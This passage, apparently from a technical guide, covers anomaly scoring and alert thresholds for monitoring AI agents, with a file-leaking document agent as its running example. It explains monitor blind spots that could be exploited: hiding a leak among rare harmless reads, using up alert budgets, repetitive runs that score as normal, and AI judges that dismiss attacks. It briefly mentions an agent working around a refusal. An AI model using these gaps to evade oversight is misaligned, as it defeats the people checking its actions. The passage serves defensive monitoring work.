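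Logarithms matter when the monitor does arithmetic with the scores. Suppose the agent's probabilities average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A monitor that flags anything three standard deviations below the average would have a threshold of −0.0005, and since probabilities can't be negative, it would never raise an alert. The same rule could work if applied to surprisals, which are negative log probabilities.

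### Too many small regions

The previous section's tree has 1,024 leaves, so the average mass per leaf is about 0.001. If routine work fills 900 leaves that evenly share 99% of the mass, each routine window scores 0.0011. A strange window in one of the other 124 leaves scores about 0.00008. The strange window correctly scores lower, but both scores look negligible.

Uneven cuts can make the order wrong. In the previous section's example, a large empty region had more mass than each small leaf of routine work. Dividing mass by volume may correct this, but it brings back the problems with density.

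Probability scores have the same weakness when applied to logs of discrete choices. In the earlier example, the document agent emails 200 clients equally often, so each client has a probability of 0.5%. A tool that the agent uses for 1% of its calls therefore looks more normal than an email to any of those clients.

Decades, the login monitor that Larroche and colleagues built, corrects for the size of the set by computing a tail probability, which statisticians call a p-value:

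tail(x) = sum of p(v) over every option v with p(v) ≤ p(x)

A low value means the event is unusual. The rare tool gets 1% if the agent has no rarer tool, while each client gets 100%. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, a routine window gets 100% and a strange one gets 1%.

*BINet* (2019), a neural network for finding anomalies in records of business processes, scores an observation by adding up the probabilities of all the options that were more likely, so unusual observations get high scores. In an example about writing a research paper, the network gives the next step "Develop Hypothesis" a probability of 0.55 and "Develop Method" 0.30. The first scores 0 and the second scores 0.55. Any other step scores at least 0.85, which is above the example's threshold of 0.8.

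Tail probabilities also make scores from different models comparable. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) worked with a system of about 2,500 detectors that kept learning from network traffic. They note that scores based on raw density can vary widely between distributions, so the same score may be alarming for one detector and ordinary for another. A tail probability always lies between 0 and 1. If the model is accurate, the chance of getting 0.01 or less is at most 1%.

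Tail probabilities don't change how events rank within one set of options. A strange window in a large empty leaf can still rank as more normal than routine windows. Ties also remain. Bridges and colleagues show that with a uniform distribution, a monitor can only flag every event or none.

A long tail of rare but harmless options can hide a harmful one. Suppose 30% of the document agent's reads are spread evenly over 3,000 files, so each file has a probability of 0.01%. The tail probability for any of these files is 30%, which rightly prevents thousands of false alarms. But if one of them is the payroll file, a read that steals it also has a tail probability of 30%, so it isn't flagged either.

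### Long sequences

To score a session, a program can multiply the probabilities of its actions. Twenty routine actions with a probability of 0.3 each give

0.3²⁰ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹

A session with nine such actions and one with a probability of 0.001 gives

0.3⁹ × 0.001 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁸

The routine session looks more than 500 times as rare because it is longer. Converting the two products into surprisal gives 34.7 bits for the routine session and 25.6 bits for the other, so the order is still wrong.

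Dividing by the number of actions fixes this example. The routine session averages 1.7 bits per action and the other averages 2.6. But a session with many slightly unlikely actions can average as high as one with a single very unlikely action. A third session of ten routine choices, each with a probability of 0.15, averages 2.7 bits and ranks as the most unusual of the three.

Tail probabilities help here if the program computes one for each action and then averages their logarithms. Suppose the choices with probability 0.15 are all among the most common options for their step, so their tail probabilities are 1. They add nothing to the score, while an action with a tail probability of 0.001 adds 10 bits. Decades combines the parts of a single event in the same way.

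Even this average dilutes the effect of a single bad action in a long session. Zohrevand and Glässer similarly say that methods that score a whole sequence by its likelihood are less able to detect short, abrupt changes. This is another reason for a live monitor to use short windows of equal length.

### Averages over trees

A forest can also turn small scores into a wrong ranking. Suppose a strange window gets a mass of 0.000001 in 99 trees, but in the last tree it happens to share a leaf with routine work and gets 0.05. Its average mass is

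(0.05 + 99 × 0.000001) / 100 = 0.0005

The last tree accounts for 99.8% of the total, so a routine window with a mass of 0.0004 in every tree ranks as the more unusual of the two.

Scoring by mass therefore protects less against bad trees than Dickens and colleagues intended. One tree out of 100 can add at most 0.01 to the average, but when routine windows average 0.0004, adding just 0.0005 is enough to make a rare window score higher than a routine one.

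Averaging the logarithms instead gives the geometric mean, which correctly scores the strange window far lower than the routine one, at about 0.0000011 compared with 0.0004. Taking the logarithm of the 0.0005 after averaging would not have corrected the order. Dickens and colleagues' (ε, φ) rule, which counts the trees where a window's mass is low, also gets this case right.

Cortes scores a point by comparing the share of points in its leaf with the share of the space that the leaf takes up. A high ratio means the point is normal. He warns that because the ratio has no upper limit, averaging it over many trees can push every point's standardised anomaly score towards zero, which means normal, so no point stands out. He recommends the geometric mean and suggests the median or a cap on the ratio as alternatives.

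His tests on 17 datasets support this advice only weakly. The table gives the AUROC for several ways of scoring the same isolation forests, and the last column is the geometric mean over all the datasets.

| Score | SpamBase | ForestCover | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, arithmetic mean with a cap | 0.619 | 0.570 | 0.784 |
| Ratio, median | 0.719 | 0.579 | 0.787 |
| Ratio, geometric mean | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.792 |
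| Isolation depth | 0.640 | 0.868 | 0.791 |

The cap had already removed the most extreme values from the arithmetic mean, so the problem is probably worse than the test shows. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, can't correct a poor density estimate. With a cruder density measure that ignores how the data's range shrinks further down a tree, it did worse than the arithmetic mean, scoring 0.574 against 0.680.

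The geometric mean also fails if any tree gives a score of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and that tree alone then determines the result. A Half-Space Tree can give a score of zero when no recent point has reached a node. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this.

### Events that have never happened

Suppose the document agent has sent 1,000 emails to 200 clients. It now writes to two new addresses, one belonging to a new client and the other to a thief. Both have a count of zero. If the model treats all new addresses as one extra option and adds 1 to every count, each gets

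(0 + 1) / (1,000 + 201) = 0.0008, or 10.2 bits

As with the tool transitions earlier, this smoothing avoids a probability of zero, which would make the product for the whole session zero. But the result depends on the constant. Adding 0.01 instead of 1 raises the surprisal of a new address to 16.6 bits, so it counts for much more in a session's average, though the two new addresses still have the same surprisal.

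More data separates such events only slowly. If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, that chance is about 5%. An event that has never occurred in 10,000 actions could therefore have a true probability of 0.03%, but it could also have one of one in a billion. To tell a one-in-100,000 event from a one-in-a-million event, the monitor would need several hundred thousand actions, which is at least a month of the document agent's work. Even in 300,000 actions, the more common event would occur only three times on average.

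No transformation of the score can do better. If two events both have a score of 0.0008, any function applied to that score returns the same result for both. This rules out logarithms, tail probabilities and rankings alike. Separating the new client from the thief takes information that the score doesn't contain:

- **Parts of the address.** If 300 of the 1,000 emails went to people at one client's domain, a new person there is less surprising than a new domain. With 60 known domains and the same smoothing, the familiar domain has a surprisal of 1.8 bits and the new one 10.1. This doesn't help if the thief uses a popular webmail service that clients also use.
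- **Other agents and users.** An address that colleagues write to every week is new only to this agent.
- **The request.** If the user asked the agent to write to the new client, the address is expected.

Decades, a model by Larroche and colleagues, learns a list of numbers for each user and computer from past events. A new computer starts with the average list for all computers, on the assumption that it will behave like its peers. The model can then give different scores to two users who connect to the same new computer. But two new computers start with identical lists, so a user's first login to either one gets the same score until the model learns more.

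### Numbers too small to store

The product of many probabilities can become too small for a computer to store in its usual number formats. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers cannot represent a positive number below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If every action has a probability of 0.3, the product rounds to exactly zero after about 620 actions. In the 32-bit format, which many machine-learning programs use, this happens after fewer than 90 actions.

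Suppose one session has 700 routine actions, and another has 690 routine actions plus ten one-in-a-million calls. If a program multiplies the probabilities of the actions in each session, both products round to zero, so the sessions get the same score. Adding the actions' surprisals (the negative base-2 logarithms of their probabilities) gives about 1,216 bits for the first session and 1,398 for the second. The program has to take the logarithm of each probability before combining them, because it can't recover the difference once both products have rounded to zero.

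Cortes recommends the same step for the long products in his trees. A five-action window is too short to cause this problem, but multiplying the densities of several hundred features could cause it.

### Standardising and ranking

Some kinds of action are harder to predict than others. Suppose the document agent's file reads average 6 bits of surprisal with a standard deviation of 2, while its database queries average 1 bit with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 7-bit read is ordinary, but a 4-bit query is six standard deviations above the average for queries. Ranking the two by raw surprisal would make the read look more unusual.

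Decades corrects for this by subtracting the average score for each type of event and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed from the training data. This can change how events of different types rank against each other, but events of the same type stay in the same order. The method needs enough examples of each type, because three emails from an agent, for example, are too few to estimate a reliable standard deviation for its emails.

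Another option is to rank each new score against, say, the last 1,000. A reviewer can easily understand "lower than 998 of the last 1,000 windows", even if the probability is 0.00008. But two windows that score below all 1,000 get the same rank, even if one has a probability of 0.00001 and the other 10⁻¹². Ranking also doesn't correct mistakes in the scores. The long routine session, with its product of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, would look strange among shorter sessions but ordinary among others of 20 actions.

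The table shows what each remedy does about each cause. "Same order" means the remedy makes the scores easier to read but doesn't move any anomaly up the ranking.

| Remedy | Small regions or large sets | Long sequences | Averages over trees | Unseen events | Underflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the finished score | Same order | Same order | Same order | Ties remain | Too late |
| Average surprisal per action | No help | Corrects for length, dilutes one bad action | No help | Ties remain | Prevents it |
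| Averaging logarithms over trees | No help | No help | Limits the effect of one high tree | Ties remain | No help |
| Smoothing | No help | Prevents a product of zero | Prevents one zero from deciding | Finite scores, but ties remain | No help |
| Tail probabilities | Correct for the size of a set; same order within it | Help if computed for each action | No help | Ties remain | No help |
| Standardising by event type | Helps between types | Helps if done for each action | No help | Ties remain within a type | No help |
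| Ranking against recent scores | Same order | Helps among sessions of equal length | Same order | Ties remain | Too late |

For the document agent, it would be sensible to smooth the counts, compute a tail probability for each action, and average the logarithms of those probabilities over a short window. A forest would instead average its logarithms over the trees. Both methods still need a separate feature for new recipients.

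Zohrevand and Glässer discuss a score called "bits of meta-rarity", which is the negative logarithm of a tail probability. If the model is correct, the score exceeds 10 bits at most once in 1,024 events on average. They warn that the score generally misses anomalies that occur in clusters, such as the document agent's 40 file reads.

### When unfamiliar data gets a high likelihood

All of these remedies assume that strange data gets a low probability. That assumption can fail for neural density models, which are neural networks that learn to assign a density, or likelihood, to each data point. A high likelihood is supposed to mean that the point is normal.

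Nalisnick et al., in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), found that models trained on one set of images often gave higher likelihoods to images from another. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Kim and colleagues cite a later test on these datasets in which the AUROC was only 0.064, meaning that when one image from each set was compared, the house number got the higher likelihood about 94% of the time.

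Dividing scores by the number of dimensions doesn't help. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reports the same reversal with per-dimension likelihoods. This is expected, because images in both sets have the same number of pixels, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

**Typical sets.** In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues argue that normal data need not lie where the density is highest. In many dimensions, for example, a bell-shaped distribution is densest at its centre, but almost all of its mass lies in a thin shell at a distance of about √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The centre is about 10¹⁶⁷ times as dense as the shell with 768 dimensions, but only about 245 times as dense with 11. Their test therefore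 flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the usual value for normal data, even when it is higher. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

**Simple data.** *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the reversal is most likely when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. Kim and colleagues give a formula for the average gap. If P is the distribution of normal data, Q is the distribution of anomalies and the model is perfect, then

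average log p on normal data − average log p on anomalies = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Suppose normal data follow a distribution P, anomalies follow a distribution Q, and the detector scores both by their likelihood under P. Anomalies get a higher average log-likelihood than normal data if H(P) − H(Q) is greater than KL(Q‖P). Here H is entropy, the average surprisal under a distribution's own probabilities, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P.

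The document agent's 40 file reads meet this condition even without a neural network. Suppose that after a normal read, the next action is another read 40% of the time, a query 35%, a search 14%, a write 10.5% and an email 0.5%. The entropy of this distribution is 1.8 bits. A run that contains only reads has zero entropy, and its KL divergence from the normal distribution is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits. Its average surprisal is therefore 1.3 bits, lower than the 1.8 bits for normal work, so the run appears more normal. A monitor that also flags unusually low average surprisal could catch it, but would also flag harmless repetitive jobs.

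**Errors in the model.** Other researchers reject the explanation based on typical sets and instead blame errors in the models' density estimates, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes. But in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) built a new outlier test on the same kind of model, and its success suggests that a failed likelihood test doesn't prove the model is poorly calibrated. Estimation errors are still a concern, since Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* that accurate density estimates in many dimensions require many samples.

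*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are spread uniformly over the space. In general, the best ranking uses the ratio of a point's density under normal behaviour to its density under anomalous behaviour, and a uniform distribution makes the second density constant. Attacks on an agent are unlikely to be uniform, because an attacker stealing data has more use for emails and file reads than for random combinations of tools. The result also depends on how the developer represents the data, the weakness that Le Lan and Dinh identified.

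For ordinary tables of features, the reversal seems to be rare. Kim and colleagues compared a neural density model with 13 other detectors on 47 such datasets. The density model had the highest average AUROC (0.858, compared with 0.801 for an isolation forest) and scored below 0.5 on only one dataset. No other detector beat it by more than 0.17 on any dataset. It also did better overall than the typicality test. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of features, usually under 100 compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and to weaker correlations between them.

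The document agent's vector of 11 features is more like those tables than like an image. Still, the researchers trained every model on normal data only and used labels to choose its settings, and a monitor without labels can do neither. Text embeddings are harder for the model, whose AUROC on the study's text datasets ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. A developer who adds embeddings to the vector therefore shouldn't expect likelihood alone to pick out the harmful emails.

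## Setting the threshold and handling the alerts

A score ranks the document agent's windows, but someone has to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alert. Harmful windows are so rare that this choice largely determines whether reviewers can use the alerts. In this section, a higher score always means a more unusual window, which requires reversing the sign for some methods.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

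Suppose the agent completes 10,000 windows a day, one of them is bad, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of windows that are bad, r is the share of bad windows that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
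| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, catching every bad window instead of 90% of them would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

Recent work on agents also shows that most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%.

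Precision also depends on what the harmless runs look like. At the same 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. A company that measures precision in an ordinary week may therefore get a much lower figure during a security audit.

Precision is higher on test sets with many failures than it would be where failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set where 87% of the agents' runs had failed. Its main detector catches 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. At those rates, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle.

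### Alert budgets and empirical quantiles

If one person can review ten alerts a day, the monitor should flag about 10 of the day's 10,000 windows, or 0.1%. A live monitor has to flag windows as they arrive, so it can't wait to rank the whole day's scores and pick the top ten. Instead, it uses as its threshold the score that 0.1% of recent windows exceeded, which is called an empirical quantile.

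An alert budget limits the reviewer's workload but does not guarantee that harmful actions will be among the alerts. On a day with no harmful actions, every alert is false. A hard limit of ten alerts a day is also risky, because an attacker could use it up with unusual but harmless actions in the morning and steal the files in the afternoon.

A single incident can also set off a burst of alerts. If every action completes a new window, the leak's 41 actions could raise about 40 alerts and use up four days' alert budget. Grouping alerts by session makes more sense, because the reviewer then sees one case.

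An empirical quantile is a reliable threshold only if future harmless scores resemble past ones and there are plenty of past scores. If the monitor has 1,000 independent scores and sets the threshold at the highest, the false positive rate will be 0.1% on average. But there is a 5% chance that the rate will exceed 0.3% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05), which would give the reviewer more than 30 false alarms a day instead of 10. With 10,000 scores and a threshold at the tenth highest, the rate typically stays within about 0.03 percentage points of the 0.1% target.

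Successive windows aren't independent. Neighbouring five-action windows share four actions, and one long job can produce hundreds of similar windows. If 10,000 windows come from 200 sessions, they may contain little more information about extreme scores than 200 independent windows.

An undetected leak in the past data can also make the threshold too high. If last week's 10,000 sampled windows include 40 from a leak, the ten highest scores may all come from it. The threshold then falls within the range of the leak's scores, and a less obvious leak can score below it without triggering an alert.

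### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a new window's score with the scores of n calibration windows that the detector did not train on:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration windows score at least as high as the new window, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A monitor that flags p-values of 0.1% or less would flag only windows that score above all 999, which is almost the same rule as an empirical quantile. Unlike the quantile rule, the conformal version comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, the chance of flagging a harmless window is at most the chosen level, whatever detector produced the scores.

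*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) sets out three conditions. The calibration windows must be normal. The same fixed rule must score both the calibration windows and the new ones. The calibration windows and a harmless new window must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

An online monitor for agents breaks all three conditions to some degree. Nobody has checked that its calibration data is clean, although a hidden leak in that data would mostly make the monitor miss attacks, not raise more false alarms. A Robust Random Cut Forest changes with every new point, so yesterday's scores come from a different rule than today's. The developer could freeze a copy of the forest each night, score a separate set of windows with it, and use that copy the next day. With Half-Space Trees, the program would have to rescore the calibration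 windows after each swap.

Violations of exchangeability are harder to fix. While the agent copies a client's archive, one harmless high-scoring window is usually followed by another, so the order of the windows matters.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. The 5% chance of a threefold excess in the previous example illustrates this. The paper offers corrected p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but the correction can make the detector miss more anomalies.

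For the document agent, it may be better to calibrate on sessions. The program records the highest window score in each past session and compares the new session's highest score with those. Separate sessions are closer to exchangeable than overlapping windows are. The monitor can still raise an alert during a session, as soon as any window crosses the threshold. With 500 sessions a day and a limit of one false alert a day, the level would be 0.2%, which requires at least 499 past sessions. This works only if the mix of short and long sessions stays about the same, since long sessions have more chances to produce a high score.

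### Limiting the share of alerts that are false

A reviewer probably cares less about the false positive rate than about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false and so waste time. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that with a fixed p-value threshold, this rate can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

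The standard way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The program sorts the m p-values from a batch and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × α / m

where α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the k windows with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the batch is one day's 10,000 windows and α is 10%. If only one window stands out, it needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less to be flagged. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration windows, so this takes at least 99,999 of them, or about ten days of the agent's work. The leak's 40 windows would each need a p-value of only 0.0004 or less, which takes at least 2,499 calibration windows. A leak that stands out in only one window is therefore much harder to flag, however good the detector is.

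Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with an isolation forest on the Shuttle dataset. They set a target of 20% false alerts, and 18% of the alerts were false. The detector found 99% of the anomalies. But about 7% of the points in Shuttle are anomalies, which makes detection far easier than when only one window in 10,000 is bad.

The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything. Online versions start with a small allowance, use some of it on each test and regain some with each alert. During a long stretch without alerts, the allowance runs down and the p-value needed for an alert shrinks towards zero. Researchers call this "alpha-death", and it would leave the monitor nearly unable to flag a leak after a quiet month.

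Rebjock and colleagues avoid alpha-death by gradually forgetting old decisions, which keeps the p-value threshold above a fixed minimum. Their method limits the share of false alerts in the recent past, not over the whole stream. They also adjust it for p-values that depend on nearby ones, as happens when windows overlap. The method still needs valid p-values.

### Modelling the extreme tail

An empirical quantile of 2,000 past scores can't provide a threshold that only one harmless window in 10,000 would exceed. Extreme value theory estimates such a threshold by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. Statisticians developed the theory further after the 1953 flood in the Netherlands, to work out how high the country should build its dikes.

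Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply this to streams. Their program, SPOT, starts with about 1,000 scores and a preliminary threshold t, which is a high quantile of those scores. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of curves for tails, to the amounts by which scores exceed t. The final threshold is

z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1)

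where q is the chosen false positive rate, n is the number of scores, Nₜ is the number above t, σ is the spread of the excesses and γ describes how slowly the tail thins out.

Suppose 40 of 2,000 windows have an average surprisal above 5 bits, and the fit gives σ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. For one false alarm in 10,000 windows, the threshold is 10.6 bits. If γ were 0.3, the threshold would be 15.4 bits. With only 40 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.17, so sampling error could account for most of the difference between these two values of γ. Extrapolation lets the developer estimate a threshold when the quantile can't provide one, but the estimate may be far off.

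*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses the same kind of model and notes that it can, in principle, reach false alarm rates below 1/n, where n is the number of scores. It tests only rates of 1% and 0.1%, not the range where the model would have the clearest advantage over a quantile.

SPOT assumes that scores are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. If the document agent's 40 excesses all come from two long jobs, the curve is effectively fitted to only two independent observations. The curve can also fit poorly when the tail mixes different kinds of events, such as large file reads and emails to new recipients. A second version, DSPOT, handles slow changes in the distribution by subtracting a recent average from each score before fitting.

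Developers often add safeguards to adaptive thresholds. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a distribution to the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 scores above that cutoff, and lets the threshold move by no more than 5% from one batch to the next. The 5% limit stops a single odd batch from making the monitor much more or less sensitive.

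### Testing recent scores together

Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, look for runs of high scores instead of single ones. Their method keeps the last 8,000 scores and computes the mean μ and standard deviation s. It also averages the last ten scores and raises an alert if

Q((average of last 10 − μ) / s) ≤ ε

where Q gives the chance that a bell-shaped variable exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations. They set ε to 0.00001, so the ten-score average must be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

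Suppose the document agent's isolation scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten-score average then has to reach 0.66 to raise an alert. If each suspicious read scores 0.76, the alert comes on the seventh of the 40 reads, while the agent is still in the folder. The quieter leak raises no alert, because one window can't lift the average to 0.66 even with the maximum score of 1.

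ε does not give the false positive rate. If scores were independent and normally distributed, this rule would almost never raise a false alarm, because an average of ten independent scores varies much less than a single score. But agents' scores come in runs, so the ten-score average varies more and the true rate is unknown. Ahmad and Purdy acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution isn't always correct.

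A conformal martingale can also detect runs by accumulating evidence from successive p-values. In one version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, a running product starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each p-value p. Six p-values of 0.05 in a row raise it to 125. If each p-value is valid given everything that came before, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 on a harmless stream. Overlapping windows can violate that condition, because a single odd action can produce low p-values in six windows.

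| Method | What it assumes | What dependence between actions does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert budget | The highest scores deserve review first | One long job can use up the budget |
| Empirical quantile | Future harmless scores resemble past ones | Fewer independent scores support the threshold |
| Conformal p-value | Clean calibration data, a fixed scorer and exchangeable points | The bound on false positives no longer holds |
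| Tail model | Independent scores, a stable distribution and a smooth tail | A few bursts can determine the fit |
| Test on recent scores | Roughly bell-shaped scores | The false positive rate no longer follows from ε |

A reasonable setup for the document agent would convert the alert budget to a conformal threshold on whole sessions and add a test on recent scores to catch bursts. The tail model is worth its extra uncertainty only if the budget is too small for the available data.

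### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor can hold each action until it has a score, or let the action run and examine it later. A forest scores an action in well under a millisecond. AI judges take longer, and the section on tests with agents gives measured times. Most of the delay comes from deciding what to do about a flagged action.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would hold about ten harmless actions a day. If a reviewer took four hours over each, ten legitimate tasks would each stall for half a working day. The monitor could reject flagged actions automatically, but then the agent would fail at legitimate work or look for a way around the refusal, as the OpenAI agent did at the Medicare website. The developer also has to decide whether the agent should stop or continue unmonitored if the monitor crashes.

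Later review delays nothing, and the reviewer can see the tool's response and the rest of the session, but by then the email has already left the company. This matters more when no one can undo the action. For the document agent, it makes sense to let file reads run and to hold emails and overwrites that score above the threshold. The monitor could also take earlier actions into account, holding a session's next email after a burst of strange reads even if the email looked ordinary on its own.

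If an alert seems serious, the company may want to shut the agent off before anyone has finished investigating. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that an agent can keep operating for hours while it waits for a human response, and recommends automatic isolation within minutes. The program should first save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations as evidence. It should then revoke the agent's credentials and notify other systems that depend on it. If the program only stopped the agent, someone could restart it with the same permissions. AWS also recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return.

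With a false positive rate of 1%, automatic isolation would shut the document agent down about 100 times a day, so isolation needs a much stricter threshold than review does. A company can measure how often the monitor would intervene by running it for a few weeks with blocking turned off. *Cortex AI Guardrails*, a guide from the cloud data company Snowflake, describes a log mode that customers can use for this purpose before they switch to blocking.

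### Google's two-stage review

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection pairs a detector that uses little compute with an AI judge. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It was still in private preview in September.

A first layer of statistical and small machine-learning models scans all traffic and flags unusual sessions. A large language model then examines those sessions and produces a verdict with a written explanation. If a case needs closer inspection, a third layer examines the individual tool calls and their parameters.

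Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a session in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the first layer flags the session because of the number and repetition of the calls. The language model then classifies the session as systematic scraping and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%. It also suggests limiting how often the user can call the tool.

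Whether the alert is a false alarm depends on whether the user had permission to export the catalogue, which the example leaves open. Google Cloud's overview of the product gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether findings with a stated probability of 95% are right 95% of the time.

The analysis runs outside the agent's live path, so it can't stop the action it is analysing. A developer can partly make up for this by having the agent's software fetch the findings and block later tool calls when severity and probability exceed set limits. In the document agent's leak, this would help only if the verdict on the file reads arrived before the email was sent.

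The service also works only with agents that run on Google's platform and log their prompts and responses. Companies that keep prompts out of their logs for confidentiality would have to change that policy to use it.

### How often a second stage dismisses a real attack

Like the second stage of Anthropic's judge, an AI model that removes false alerts will also remove some true ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this on security alerts from two-day runs that included legitimate surprises, such as a service launch and a reorganisation. The model cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which part of an attack was visible to it. This left between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the first stage had caught with no alerts in the analysts' queue.

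If the document agent's monitor behaved the same way, a first stage with a 1% false positive rate would pass on 100 false alarms a day, and the second stage would reduce them to 10. The chance of catching the bad window would drop from 90% to between 43% and 58%. A stricter first-stage threshold, with a 0.1% false positive rate, would also produce 10 false alarms a day without the second stage. The AI model is therefore worth adding only if the stricter threshold would be even less likely to catch the bad window.

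Part of the problem is that models close alerts without looking at enough evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares AI systems that investigate security alerts and finds that they often dismissed real attacks after their searches returned no records. The paper's own system, AIDA, retrieved some records for every attack alert before deciding. Across 1,247 alerts, it wrongly dismissed seven attacks. The paper also warns against judging such a system by how few alerts it sends to analysts without checking how many attacks it misses.

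### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published one of the few detailed counts of what reviewers find behind alerts about real agents. Its detector uses AI models to judge agent traces, mainly for signs that a user is misusing an agent for cyberattacks. It is not an unsupervised forest, and the figures are the company's own. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from Snowflake's internal data:

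| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real problems, precision would be only 8%. Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the agent's technique and the model's confidence could not replace knowing who had authorised the work.

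Snowflake cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions for review, so the review can't show how many problems the detector missed. Snowflake also did the review before it let the detector block anything.

Snowflake also describes a two-stage version in which a small model screens every trace and a more capable model assesses the flagged ones, using information about people's roles and permissions. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts once it took their authorised tasks into account.

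In a separate trial on about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping. Three other AI models also reviewed every trace, including those the detector had not flagged, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This provides some check for problems the detector missed, though the models can all miss the same problem.

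Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. A forest-based monitor should attach the user's request, the agent's permissions and the preceding actions to every alert.

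## Keeping the baseline current as the agent changes

A threshold chosen in March is right only while the agent behaves as it did in March. Drift is a change in normal behaviour over time, and it usually isn't caused by an attack. The company might move the document agent to a new version of its language model, give it a sixth tool, rewrite its instructions or start sending it leases instead of supplier contracts. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists similar causes and treats drift as an inherent property of deployed agents, not an occasional fault.

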